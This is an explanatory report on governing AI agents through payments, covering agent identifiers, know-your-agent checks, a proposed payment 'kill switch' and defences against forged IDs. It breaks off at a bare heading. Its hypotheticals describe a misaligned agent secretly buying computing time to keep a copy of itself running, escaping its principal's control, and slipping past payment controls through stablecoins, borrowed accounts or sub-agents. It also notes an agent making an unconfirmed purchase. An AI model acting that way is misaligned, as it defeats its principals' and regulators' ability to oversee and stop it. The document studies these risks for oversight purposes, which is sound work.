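# Using payment systems to make AI agents visible: identifiers, know-your-agent rules, registries and logs

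## AI agents, payments and what each party to a payment can see

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as purchases, with little human supervision. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, a summary of the card network's research with the data firm Artemis, reports that agents now book travel, reorder stock and buy data and computing time. They use payment systems that banks and card companies built for human customers. Those companies can tell from an ordinary payment whose account paid, but usually not whether the account holder or software decided to buy. Since 2024, researchers, central bank staff and payment firms have proposed ways for a payment to show which agent took part, on whose authority and what record supports it.

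### Agents and the people behind them

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines agency as the degree to which a system acts directly in the world to achieve long-term goals, with little human intervention or instruction on how to do so. An image classifier has almost no agency. The paper doesn't count a language model on its own as an agent either, but the model becomes more agentic when developers give it tools, a memory and some way of planning. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note from the International Monetary Fund, gives the example of a system that monitors the level of a household's gas tank, finds the cheapest propane supplier and arranges the refill.

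In the example used from here on, a firm asks its agent to restock the office, and the agent spends $240 on paper and toner at an online shop. The firm is the *principal*, the person or organisation that an agent acts for and that others can hold to account. The firm is responsible for the bill even if an employee typed the request. The *deployer* is the company that runs the agent and provides it to users. It may use a model built by another company, as Microsoft has done by putting OpenAI's models into its own products.

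Thousands of other firms may use the same agent product. Each running copy, with its own user, history and tools, is an *agent instance*. Two instances can behave differently because they have different instructions and access to different outside services. The distinction matters for payments because identifying the product that bought the toner doesn't identify the copy that bought it or the firm that copy was working for. An agent can also start other agents to do part of a job, and in 2024 Chan and colleagues wrote that no method existed for determining when one had done so.

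Chan and colleagues use *visibility* to mean information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. This is different from explaining why a model produced a particular output. A bank could know which agent paid a bill and for whom without knowing how the agent chose the supplier.

A *misaligned agent* pursues goals that its developers and principal did not intend. The office agent would be misaligned if it began placing small orders for computing time that nobody at the firm had asked for, in order to keep a copy of itself running. A thief who tells an agent to spend from a stolen card poses a different problem, because the agent is doing what its user wants. An agent that escaped its principal's control could use money to rent computers, buy access to services and pay people for work it could not do itself. With its own funds, it could keep running after the principal had closed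 the accounts and switched off the machines it had depended on.

### The parties to a payment

Most payments involve a payer, a seller, a bank for each of them, and a network that carries messages between the banks. The card industry calls the payer's bank the *issuer* and the seller's bank the *acquirer*. An agent's deployer is not part of this arrangement unless it also handles the payment.

Banks and other financial firms have a legal duty to verify who their customers are, known as *know your customer*, or KYC. When the firm in the example opened its account, the bank asked for its registration papers and the names of the people who own or control it, checked their identity documents and compared the names with sanctions lists. The bank must also keep watching for activity that does not fit the customer and report suspicious cases to the authorities. These checks apply to the account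 holder, so even a bank that has completed them does not know who, or what, is giving the instructions at a given time. A shop has no general duty to identify someone who buys toner. Zhuoqun Bian, president of Ant Digital Technologies, part of the Chinese payments group Ant, told a conference in September 2026 that financial firms would also have to ask whom an agent belongs to and who authorised it (Gordon, 2026, *‘Know your agent’*). Such checks are called *know your agent*, or KYA.

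A *digital signature* is a number that shows that the holder of a secret key approved a particular message. The signer's software first generates a linked pair of numbers: a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. To sign, the software computes the signature from the message and the private key. Anyone with the message, the signature and the public key can then run a check that succeeds only if all three match. If someone changes "$240" to "$2,400" after signing, the check fails. Designers choose the mathematics so that nobody can practically produce a valid signature without the private key. The check shows which key signed the message, but people have to find out who holds that key by other means. If an agent has access to its principal's key, nobody can tell its signatures from the principal's own.

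### One purchase over three routes

In the simplest version of the purchase, the firm has given the agent its own means of payment, and nobody has added anything to show that an agent is involved.

**Card.** The agent enters the company card's number, expiry date and security code on the shop's checkout page and gives the office as the delivery address. The shop passes the card details to its acquirer, which sends an authorisation request over the card network to the issuer. The request includes the card number, the amount, the shop's name, a code for its line of business and a marker showing that the sale took place online. The issuer checks that the account can cover $240, scores the request for signs of fraud and replies, normally within seconds. The money moves later. Sometimes the issuer asks for further verification, such as a code that it sends to the cardholder's phone. An employee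 can pass the code on, or the agent can read it if the firm has given it access to the messages. Either way, the issuer learns that someone or something with access to the phone responded, but not whether a person chose the goods.

**Bank transfer.** The shop issues an invoice for $240. The agent logs in to the firm's online banking with a password the firm gave it, enters the shop's account number, the amount and the invoice number, and confirms. The firm's bank debits the firm and sends the instruction to a clearing system, a central service through which banks exchange transfers. The shop's bank receives the instruction and credits the shop, which matches the invoice number to the order and ships the boxes. Because the agent worked inside the bank's own website, the firm's bank has a record of the session's time, device and internet address. The bank may find something odd in that record,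 but the password was correct, so it has grounds to treat the session as its customer's.

A **stablecoin** is a digital token whose issuer aims to keep it equal in value to a currency, usually the dollar. A blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain, records who holds the tokens, and anyone can read the large public blockchains. The agent controls a wallet, which is software that stores a private key. The wallet's address on the ledger derives from the matching public key. To pay, the agent signs an instruction to move 240 tokens from its address to the shop's. The network's computers check the signature and the balance, then record the transfer. Neither the buyer's bank nor the shop's takes part. Exchanges that sell stablecoins for ordinary money generally have to carry out KYC checks, but a person or a program can create a wallet in moments without anyone's permission.

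Agents can also pay without a checkout page. Under x402, a payment protocol developed by the crypto exchange Coinbase, a server responds to an agent's request with a demand for payment, and the agent pays in stablecoin and repeats the request with proof of payment. Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone* describes this as a way to avoid account set-up and human approval, which slow software down. Skipping those steps also removes opportunities for someone to notice what kind of buyer is making the purchase.

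The parties learn the following from the $240 purchase.

| | Card | Bank transfer | Stablecoin |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Payer's bank** | The firm's verified identity, the amount, the shop and its line of business; usually not the items | The firm's verified identity, the amount, the shop's account, the invoice number, details of the online session | Nothing about this purchase; perhaps an earlier payment to an exchange |
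| **Network** | Card number, amount, shop, both banks | Both banks and accounts, amount, invoice number | Both wallet addresses, amount and time, all open to the public |
| **Seller** | Items, delivery address, card details, traces of the browser and internet address | Items, delivery address, payer's name, traces from the order page | Items, delivery address, payer's wallet address, traces from the order page |
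| **Seller's bank** | Card number, amount, its own customer's name | Payer's name, amount, invoice number | Nothing until the shop sells its tokens for dollars |

None of these entries records that an agent acted, and no party needs to know that to do its part. The issuer needs to know that the account is good, the network needs to know where to send the message, and the shop needs to know that it will get its money. Visa observes that payments an agent makes on a person's behalf look a lot like ordinary online shopping, and that traditional commerce assumes a human buyer who has judgment and can bear responsibility. Davidovic and Tourpe trace this assumption to payment systems, which engineers designed around instructions from individuals.

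The shop has the best chance of guessing that the buyer is software. An order from a data centre's internet address, or a form completed in half a second, suggests it. An agent that works through an ordinary browser on the firm's own laptop leaves fewer of these signs, and a shop that wants the sale has little reason to look for them.

The deployer has much more information. According to Chan and colleagues, it generally has access to everything its agent puts out and, in principle, to everything the agent receives, though it may choose not to store what the agent receives, to protect users' privacy. A provider of an outside service sees only the part that concerns that service. The shop knows about its own $240 order but not about the dozen orders the same agent may have placed elsewhere that morning, and the bank sees a series of payments without the request that led to them. Most proposed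 measures add some of what the deployer or the principal knows to the payment, for instance through an *agent identifier*, a label that shows an agent took part, or a *mandate*, a signed record of what the principal has authorised. Card companies have begun to sell versions of this. Mastercard advertises that its Agent Pay product recognises and authenticates agents, for the benefit of issuers, acquirers and merchants.

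### How far agents already make payments

Agents still account for very little of the activity on card networks. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reported in late October that Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its 2026 financial year but did not disclose how many came from agents. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said that agent purchases would remain "very small" compared with the rest of the business through 2027. According to research that Mastercard cited in July, agents accounted for 0.4% of the world's e-commerce transactions and 0.2% of their value. If those figures are right, the average agent purchase is worth about half as much as the average online purchase.

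Jorn Lambert, Mastercard's head of product, was more optimistic than McInerney. In an interview with Roberts for *AI agents are shopping like never before* (2026), he spoke of "a bit of a turning point" and credited personal agents for the mass market, such as Meta's Muse. Both companies sell payment services for agents, so McInerney's caution is more informative than Lambert's optimism.

Stablecoin payments are far more numerous and mostly tiny. By mid-October, the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis had counted more than 138 million agent payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase launched, according to Grigera Naón's *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (2026). A study described in EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026) found 136.7 million settlements on Base worth $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each. The office-supplies order was worth about as much as 740 of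 these. After removing the test payments and sham trades they could identify, Visa and Artemis counted 109.6 million x402 transactions worth $15.0 million on all blockchains up to 21 April 2026, or about 14 cents each.

These totals are not a count of active AI agents, because an ordinary script can also pay over x402. The Base study notes that its classifications do not establish what the payments were for. PYMNTS's *AI Micropayments Point to Crypto’s Role in Agentic Commerce* (2026), from a trade news outlet for the payments industry, also says that the scale of truly autonomous commerce is harder to establish than the headline counts suggest.

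Forecasts of consumer spending through agents vary widely. The consultancy McKinsey projected in January 2026 that agents could orchestrate as much as $5 trillion of it by 2030. Hobart-Williams notes that other analysts expect a tiny fraction of that.

Sellers often cannot tell how much of their trade comes from agents. Only 23% of merchants can clearly identify both the visits and the purchases that AI drives, according to PYMNTS's *How 23% of Merchants Captured Retail’s Next Agentic Commerce Advantage* (2026). The figure appears to come from the survey used for Visa's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026), which covered 1,185 merchants in the United States, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates early in the year.

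## The argument for governing AI agents through payment systems

A payment system that could recognise agents could also restrict them. In September 2025, Peter Denton of the Bank of England's Payments Operations Division proposed in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* that authorities use banks, card networks and similar services to monitor agents and, if necessary, cut them off. The article appeared on Bank Underground, a blog where the Bank's staff publish their own views, and does not represent the policy of the Bank or its committees.

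### From chips to payments

Denton begins with the problem that an AI agent may run on several cloud services in several countries, so there is often no single machine to switch off. Many proposals for controlling powerful AI focus on the earlier stage of training the model, which takes large numbers of advanced chips. Denton argues that computing power makes a good control point because it is detectable (a data centre full of chips is hard to hide), excludable (suppliers can refuse a buyer) and quantifiable (officials can count the chips), and because its supply chain is concentrated (few companies make the chips). The European Union's AI Act and a since-rescinded Biden administration executive order both included provisions for monitoring the use of such chips.

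Controlling training helps less once a model exists. Developers can make a trained model much more capable with little extra computing power by improving its prompts, letting it read longer inputs or connecting it to tools. The AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner calls this *unhobbling*. Denton treats money as another tool of this kind. An agent with money can hire people, rent computers, pay other AI systems to do work it does badly, or buy advertising to change what people think of AI.

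Denton argues that payments share the properties that make chips governable. Every payment has an amount, and a small number of clearing banks, card networks and messaging services handle much of the traffic. These companies can observe a transaction and refuse it. Denton draws on Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, political scientists who study how global networks come to depend on a few central nodes. Whoever controls such a node, or has legal power over the company that does, can watch what passes through it and shut others out. Farrell and Newman call the first power the *panopticon* effect, after a prison design that lets one guard see into every cell, and the second the *chokepoint* effect. SWIFT, the service that carries payment messages between banks, has given governments both powers. The United States has used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist finance since 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT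 disconnected Iranian banks that were under European sanctions.

Laws against money laundering already make banks use both powers on human customers. Denton would extend them to agents, and says enforcement could be imperfect as long as it was centralised enough to hinder unwanted behaviour. If agents come to rely on companies such as Visa, SWIFT and Stripe, withdrawing access could work as a "kill switch". Authorities could restore access if their fears proved exaggerated, so Denton calls the approach "reversible unhobbling".

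Denton names five possible regulations, drawing partly on work by Chan and colleagues, but does not develop them in detail. They might work as follows for the office-supplies agent.

| Denton's proposal | A possible version for the office agent |
|---|---|
| Mandatory registration of wallets that agents control | The firm registers the agent's wallet with an authority before the agent can use it |
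| Tighter management of APIs, the interfaces through which programs send each other requests | The bank accepts the agent's instructions only through an interface with its own credentials |
| Limits on purpose, or caps on the number or value of payments | The agent may buy office supplies, up to $500 a month |
| Flagging and escalation of unusual activity by agents | A series of small payments for computing time goes to a person for review |
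| Powers, prepared in advance, to deny service in high-risk situations | Banks and card networks have a rehearsed procedure for refusing all the agent's payments |

Together these would create a two-tier financial system, in which people would keep their current freedom over their own money and agents would spend inside a separate, restricted tier. Denton suggests that a central bank could hold the emergency powers where financial stability was at risk, consumer regulators could oversee the registration of wallets, and industry could write the interface standards. A new authority for AI agents could instead do all of this.

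### How much an agent needs money

Denton supports the claim about capability with examples. In the best known, from 2023, GPT-4 hired a person through the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out. The example shows that a payment can get an agent past an obstacle, but not how much a budget adds to what an agent can do. In some places Denton writes that control over payments would be a powerful lever *if* financial access makes agents much more capable. Elsewhere Denton drops this condition and writes that, at least in today's economy, "AI systems without financial access cannot act at a meaningful scale".

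A kill switch that cuts off an AI agent's payments may not stop it, because buying is only one way to get resources. In her speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) described the hacking ability of AI agents as the most immediate concern for financial stability. An agent that can break into other people's servers doesn't have to rent any. It might also persuade its principal to pay for something, or use free services. Losing access to payments would hamper an agent that has to buy what it needs more than one that is good at stealing. If hacking skills keep improving, the kill switch will be least effective against the most capable agents.

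The comparison with chips is also weaker on measurement. The computing power used to train a model gives a rough idea of what the model can do, but the size of a payment is little help in predicting what an agent will do with its purchase. The office agent could spend $240 on toner or on renting a server, and only the server could help it keep a copy of itself running. A bank would have to look at what kind of seller received the money, and even that is a crude guide.

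### An agent that uses a person's account

Agents can be hard to detect even when their payments are easy to detect. The firm's bank records every payment from the firm's account but, as the office purchase showed, nothing in that record marks the ones that software made. Regulators of computing power have an easier task here because the chips they find are the thing they want to regulate.

Suppose the office agent starts renting servers without permission and the bank wants to stop it. If the agent has its own card number, the issuer can cancel that number without affecting the firm's other payments. If it uses the company card, cancelling the card also stops employees from paying. If it has the password for the firm's online banking, the firm can change the password, but this won't help if the agent can read the message that confirms the change. The bank could freeze the account, but then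 nobody at the firm would get paid. Cutting off payment access could therefore stop an agent that uses its principal's account, provided that somebody had noticed the agent and was prepared to cut off the principal too. Even then, an agent with the details of a second account could keep making payments.

Denton concedes that the boundary between human and agent activity will blur, and gives an example. A *Washington Post* journalist found that OpenAI's Operator agent had spent $31 on a dozen eggs, including a $3 priority fee and a $3 tip, without asking for confirmation. The agent's own safeguards should have prevented this purchase, but a bank would have had little reason to question a $31 grocery order.

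Events in late 2026 suggest that banks can recognise some of these agents. PYMNTS's *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (2026) reports that major American banks are finding and removing outside agents that act inside customers' accounts. Royal Bank of Canada has gone further and decided to block other companies' personal agents from its online banking, according to PYMNTS's *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks* (2026). Citi has so far relied on a new warning in its online user agreement, which PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) describes.

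This is better for Denton than the office purchase would suggest, because a bank that can remove an agent from an account does not have to freeze the account. But nobody outside the banks knows how many agents they miss, and they presumably catch the ones that behave least like people. The controls also cover only the banks' own websites and apps, so an agent that Royal Bank of Canada has shut out of online banking can still type its principal's card number into a shop's checkout page.

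The two-tier system has the same weakness, because someone has to sort payers into the tiers. A principal who finds the agents' tier slow or restrictive can give the agent a password and let it spend as a person. Denton's plan therefore depends on a way to find undeclared agents, those that transact without an identifier, and none of the five regulations provides one.

### Crypto and the conversion points

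Denton anticipates the objection that an agent could hold a crypto wallet and pay under a pseudonym, out of the banks' reach. Denton replies that most meaningful economic activity, such as procurement and hiring, is still tied to regulated finance. Crypto users therefore have to convert between tokens and ordinary money at some point, and authorities can monitor the exchanges where they do so. Denton also expects crypto to become more centralised than its design implies. Research on complex systems suggests that many kinds of networks develop hubs, and the likely hubs in crypto are exchanges and stablecoin issuers.

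The figures for 2026 support Denton on scale, since agents make many stablecoin payments that add up to very little money. Demand may be even weaker than those figures suggest. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), the law firm's July briefing, reports that volumes on the x402 protocol had "materially tapered off", which raised doubts about whether incentives had produced the early demand. Chainalysis's October count does not settle whether demand has weakened, because it is a running total and would not fall even if payments slowed.

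There are also signs of the concentration that Denton predicted. Coinbase developed both x402 and Base, and the companies that issue the largest stablecoins can freeze the tokens held at a particular address. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, describes a further intermediary, the *facilitator*. The agent signs an approval for a transfer, and the facilitator submits the transaction to the blockchain and may cover the network's fee. A facilitator could refuse to serve an agent, much as a bank could. But the survey also describes agents that submit transactions and pay the fees themselves, so an agent can do without a facilitator. A buyer of advanced chips has no such alternative when the main suppliers refuse to sell. Concentration gives a regulator control only when the hub is difficult to leave, and agents may be using these hubs because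 they are convenient.

The conversion points are of limited use because the agent may never reach one. If the office agent pays the shop 240 tokens, the shop, not the agent, later sells them for dollars. The exchange has checked the shop's identity but knows nothing about the agent's, and the tokens may have arrived with those of thousands of other buyers. Staff at the exchange could follow the public ledger back to the agent's address and refuse tokens from it, but only after someone had identified that address as a problem. An agent that earned tokens by selling a service and spent them on other services would not need an exchange.

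Two of the 2026 papers give reasons to expect more agents to pay this way. Zhang and colleagues consider card networks a poor fit for frequent, tiny purchases because they authorise each payment separately. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, points out that an agent cannot become a customer in conventional finance without dealing with account opening, identity checks and questions of liability. In decentralised finance, where programs on a blockchain provide financial services, software can already control an address and trade from it. Gong expects agents to try new kinds of transaction there first, but does not claim that decentralised finance is safer.

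Denton's reply therefore works well for an agent that wants to hire staff or order goods from ordinary suppliers, but less well for one that wants data, software services or computing time, which agents already buy with stablecoins. These markets are small but important, because a misaligned agent trying to keep itself running would need computing time before it needed office supplies.

### Seeing agents and stopping them

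Denton presents payment systems as a way both to observe agents and to shut them down, but either power can exist without the other. Anyone can see a stablecoin transfer on a public blockchain, though no bank can refuse it. Royal Bank of Canada can turn an agent away without learning whose it is or what it was trying to buy.

Stopping an agent is the harder of the two, because one open route is enough for it to continue. Denton's remark that enforcement can be imperfect comes from the fight against money laundering, where authorities try to raise costs for many criminals and some always get through. That standard may be good enough for agents that commit petty fraud. For a single agent buying computers to copy itself onto, getting through once could be enough, and withdrawing its access afterwards would not undo the purchase. A kill switch would also become harder to use as businesses came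 to depend on agents for their supplies, because cutting off a widely used agent product would interrupt thousands of legitimate orders.

Authorities may be able to stop most agents more simply, by ordering their deployers to switch them off, without involving the payment system. Bank Underground's *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a later post on the same staff blog, states that agentic AI always requires human deployment and that the deployer remains legally responsible for what the agent does. Such an order works while the deployer is still in control. Denton's kill switch would be needed when the deployer has lost control or refuses to act, but the agent is then also least likely to be paying through a registered wallet.

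Observing agents requires identifying fewer of their payments than controlling them does. A bank that could identify even a third of the payments agents make would learn what they normally buy, how often and for how much, and could use that to judge the payments it was unsure about. It might not catch a misaligned agent, which would have reason to keep its payments from being identified. A record of spending also doesn't show whether the spending was allowed. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports a discussion among bankers of this problem, in which a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

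Denton's five regulations divide along the same line. Registering wallets and flagging unusual activity would mainly produce information, caps and emergency powers would restrict agents, and tighter control of interfaces could do either. The restrictions depend on the information, since a bank cannot apply a cap to agents it does not recognise. But restrictions could also reduce the information available, because a strict cap or an outright ban gives principals a reason to pass their agents off as themselves, which would hide some agent payments. Denton ends by suggesting that authorities might start with ways to learn how agents use the financial system, and the evidence supports this suggestion better than it supports the kill switch.

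### The official response

The Bank of England has since taken up agentic payments, for different reasons from Denton's. Its Financial Policy Committee looks for threats to the stability of the British financial system. According to the Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), members saw little evidence that financial firms had adopted advanced AI in ways that endangered the system, but expected the risks to grow, perhaps quickly. They worried that firms would deploy agents without considering the harm to others, such as more payments fraud. The committee asked the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets, to examine the risks of agents in payments and trading.

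Breeden's speech in June identified the main regulatory problems as how users give agents their consent, who bears the loss when a transaction is wrong or fraudulent, and how to keep competing technical standards from splitting the market. "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents," Breeden said, adding that it was unrealistic to expect a human to approve everything agents do. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, saw this as a possible change of course after the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient. Breeden also mentioned kill switches under discussion that would halt trading across a financial market if faulty AI models caused a crash. Neither the speech nor the March record proposes cutting misaligned agents off from payments.

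In October the FCA announced plans for a framework covering agents' identity, the authority people delegate to them, accountability and the execution of transactions, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). The Financial Policy Committee returned to the subject in November. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes a concern that agents could move deposits and investments quickly, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond to a shortage of cash, even if every agent did what its principal wanted. The committee also discussed the banks that have restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts, and the unsettled question of who compensates a customer when an agent's transaction goes wrong. The article adds that financial firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented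 and what authority it had.

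## Agent identifiers attached to transactions

None of the records of the $240 purchase showed that an agent had made it. An agent identifier would add that fact to the payment. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al.) defines an agent identifier as a label that indicates whether AI agents are involved in an interaction, and which ones. The deployer attaches the label to some of the agent's outputs, such as an order to a shop or an instruction to a bank. Only certain parties can see the label, and it may come with further information about the agent.

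Several of the same researchers developed the idea later that year in *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which proposes an ID for each agent instance and compares it to an aircraft's tail number. A tail number identifies one plane, so an inspector can use it to look up that plane's maintenance history and facts about every plane of its type.

### Labels that already exist

Online services already use several labels and tests that look similar but do a different job.

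| | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Watermark**, a pattern hidden in text, images or sound | AI generated the content | Which system or instance generated it |
| **API token**, a code that a program presents to an online service | Which user or device is making requests to that service | Whether the same agent is also using other services |
| **User account** | Whose account the activity belongs to | Which of that user's agents acted |
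| **CAPTCHA** | Whether the visitor seems to be human | Which program the visitor is, or whose |

For payments, the API token is the closest of these and its limits matter most. If the office agent malfunctions and floods a shop with orders, the shop can cancel the agent's token. But the agent can then move to another shop, which can't connect it with the trouble at the first. Chan, Wei and colleagues point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) that internet addresses don't solve this, because they can change and several users may share one. A watermark could in principle contain an agent's ID, but an instruction to pay $240 has very little room to hide a pattern, so the identifier would more likely be sent openly in a field of the message.

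### What to label, and who sees it

A designer first has to choose which outputs carry the identifier. The office agent's search for toner prices probably doesn't need one, but its order does. Chan and colleagues suggest that any purchase could merit an identifier, while other outputs might need one only above a threshold, such as a request for a large amount of computing power. A threshold could miss the misaligned office agent described earlier, because it bought computing time in small orders.

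The designer also has to decide who can see the identifier. For a payment, the candidates are the bank, the seller, and the company that provides the interface through which programs send instructions to the bank. That company may be the bank itself.

The bank could do the most with the identifier. It could group all the payments that one agent makes from the firm's account, and block that agent without disabling the account. But it would still not see that the money was spent on toner, or see any payments from the firm's account at another bank.

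The shop knows what the agent ordered, and with an identifier it could also refuse agents that lack some security certificate or report a faulty agent to its deployer. But Chan and colleagues warn that businesses may try to influence particular instances they recognise, for example by getting them to recommend the business's products.

An outside interface provider that serves many customers or several banks might be the first to notice one agent product sending odd instructions from hundreds of accounts, and it could delay or refuse those instructions. But it would know little about the agents' principals, and it would not see instructions that an agent sent through the bank's website instead.

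Chan and colleagues think a bank that receives an agent's ID should pass it on to the other side of the transaction. This is simplest for a bank transfer, where the deployer sends the ID to its bank with the payment instruction. In a card purchase, the agent deals with the shop, so the ID has to travel from the shop through the acquirer and the card network to the issuer. If one of them leaves it out of the message, the parties after it don't receive the ID.

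Finally, the identifier can be more or less specific. It might show only that some agent took part, which would be enough to count agent payments. Such a count would be useful because few merchants can currently tell which of their sales come from agents. But to stop or investigate one agent, a bank needs an identifier unique to that agent.

### What an ID contains

*IDs for AI Systems* describes an ID as a container for an identifier and a set of *attributes*. The identifier is a unique string of characters that refers to an instance. The attributes can be any information about that instance or the system it belongs to, and the ID can include them directly or link to them.

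Chan and colleagues write the identifier string in the format system:instance. The office agent's might be "officebuyer-3:81c7". Every customer's copy of the product would share the part before the colon, and the part after it would be unique to this firm's copy. If the deployer replaced the underlying model or trained it further on new data, the first part would change, because the new version might behave differently.

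Deciding when an instance ends and a new one begins is harder. The paper treats an instance as roughly one chat session, so a new session gets a new identifier. If the user reopens a saved session, the paper tentatively suggests keeping the old identifier, since any earlier incidents are still relevant. If a firm started a new session for every order, its bank would see an instance with no history each time. The bank could recognise the product but couldn't track the agent's conduct over months. Including a label for the user in the ID could solve this, but the paper suggests that may be appropriate only in high-stakes settings. Identity binding goes further by connecting the agent to a verified legal identity.

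*Visibility into AI Agents* calls the set of attributes an *agent card* and lists what it might contain. Some entries cover the underlying system, including its test results and previous incidents. Others cover the instance, including its goal, its permissions, the tools it can use, whether it has a fixed lifetime and how easily a person can intervene. The card might also name the user, the developers and the company that supplies the computers. *IDs for AI Systems* proposes a shorter list to start with: a system card (the developer's description of the system and its tests), a database of incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

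The longer list would be more useful to a bank. If the office agent's card gave its goal as restocking the office, a payment for a rented server would stand out, whereas the same payment from an agent that manages websites would be routine. The card would need to show only what the agent's principal had asked it to do, not that the agent was misaligned. But the longer list also exposes more about the firm, and both papers propose limiting who can see the sensitive parts. For instance, only a government authority might be able to see the user's identity.

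### Forged and borrowed IDs

A bank that receives an ID has to know that nobody has changed it, that the deployer it names issued it, and that it belongs to the agent making the payment. Chan and colleagues describe an attack on each of these conditions and a defence against each attack that uses existing technology.

In *tampering*, an attacker alters a genuine ID on its way to the bank, perhaps by deleting a link to past incidents. The suggested defence is TLS, the encryption that protects connections to secure websites. But TLS protects one connection at a time, and a card payment passes through several companies that each read the message before sending it on. If the deployer also signed the ID, any of these companies could detect an earlier change.

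In *ID spoofing*, the attacker invents an ID and claims that a well-known deployer issued it. A digital signature defends against this if the bank knows which public key belongs to the deployer. A trusted third party could vouch for the key, as certificate authorities do for websites.

In *instance spoofing*, the attacker copies the office agent's genuine ID and attaches it to a different agent. The signature is still valid because the deployer did sign that ID. The defence is to bind the ID to a particular output. The paper cites C2PA, a standard for attaching verifiable statements about origin to content such as images. For a payment, the deployer could sign the ID together with the amount, the shop and the order number. A copied signature would then be valid only for $240 of office supplies from that shop, and the bank could reject a second payment with the same order number.

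The paper offers these defences as illustrations and does not test them. They protect only the link between an ID and an agent, so a deployer can still sign a statement that is wrong or out of date. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card it published with the first one. And if an attacker takes over the office agent by hiding instructions in a web page that it reads, the attacker's purchases will carry a valid ID. So will any purchases the agent makes if it is misaligned. The ID would help someone trace a suspicious payment to the agent, but it would not help them detect that the payment was suspicious.

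Users can lend IDs, or use an agent that has one to buy things for an agent that doesn't. Chan and colleagues compare this to an adult buying alcohol for a minor and think it would be difficult to prevent. They also worry that investigators could trust a stolen or forged ID and accuse an innocent user. They recommend that an ID should not be the only evidence in an investigation.

### The $240 purchase with an ID

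Suppose the firm's agent pays by bank transfer and its deployer issues IDs. The agent places the order and prepares the payment. The deployer's software signs the ID "officebuyer-3:81c7" together with the amount, the shop and the invoice number, and sends everything to the firm's bank. The bank checks the signature, records the ID next to the payment and passes the ID to the shop's bank, which gives it to the shop. If the shop receives the same order forty times, it can report the ID to the deployer, which can stop that copy of the agent without interrupting the product's other customers.

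Now suppose the agent creates a sub-agent to compare prices and make the purchase. What the bank learns depends on where the sub-agent runs.

| Where the sub-agent runs | What the payment still shows | What may be lost |
|---|---|---|
| With the same deployer | A new instance identifier, with a link to the office agent's ID | Little, if the bank or an investigator can follow the link |
| With another deployer that issues IDs | The other deployer's system and instance | The connection to the office agent, unless its ID went along with the request |
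| On a server that the office agent rents and runs | The account or card that paid | Any sign that an agent took part |

*IDs for AI Systems* calls the link in the top row a link between *ancestor* and *descendant* instances, or parent and child. In the paper's example, a user's agent creates many sub-agents, some with other deployers, to make scam phone calls. The phone company records each caller's ID, and the police follow the links back to the first agent and its user. The paper concedes that the police might manage this anyway by tracing internet addresses, so in this case IDs might only save time.

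Links matter for spending limits too. If the bank allowed each instance $500 a month, an agent with ten sub-agents could spend $5,500 unless the bank used the links to add up their payments.

A deployer can easily record the link between an agent and its sub-agent when its own software starts the sub-agent. But if a user copies an agent's instructions into a new session by hand, the deployer sees two instances that seem unrelated. It could look for similarities between the same user's sessions, though Chan and colleagues consider this invasive and perhaps appropriate only where the stakes are high. When the sub-agent runs with a different deployer, recording the link requires cooperation, because the second deployer sees only an ordinary customer request. In the bottom row, no link can be recorded because nobody issues the sub-agent an ID.

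### What the researchers recommended

Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with IDs. They think IDs are most justified where an AI system can have a large effect on the world, such as in financial transactions or contact with people. Governments could require certain important services to obtain IDs, and banks could ask for them when an agent makes a large transaction.

The paper recommends inconveniencing agents without IDs instead of excluding them. A payment service could limit how many requests they make in a given time. A limit of ten orders an hour wouldn't affect an office manager who orders toner by hand, but it would slow down an agent placing hundreds. The service could also reward agents that present an ID by letting them skip CAPTCHAs.

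The reasons given for this caution are that IDs are a burden to implement, they create ways of tracking users, and agents without them could be shut out of much of the economy. People who run agents on their own computers have no deployer to issue an ID, so *IDs for AI Systems* suggests a service for them modelled on Let's Encrypt, which automatically gives websites free security certificates. *Visibility into AI Agents* had considered a stricter rule, under which financial institutions could restrict agents that lacked identifiers from trusted deployers. It also noted that users might then have to rely on deployers that served them badly.

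The proposals fit large payments better than the small ones agents mostly make now. Neither 2024 paper gives an amount for a "large" transaction, but any plausible figure would exempt the millions of stablecoin payments of a few cents that agents make, and probably the $240 order. A rate limit would help with rapid streams of tiny payments, but not with an agent that rented one cheap server a day.

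In the 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues add two practical difficulties. IDs are useful only if the other parties can recognise them, so the first deployers to issue them gain little. And a service that deals with both agents and ordinary software can't easily demand an ID from everything that isn't human, because ordinary programs don't have one. A missing ID therefore doesn't show that a person made the payment, since it could have come from the firm's payroll software, which pays wages automatically every month.

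### Algorithm identifiers in securities trading

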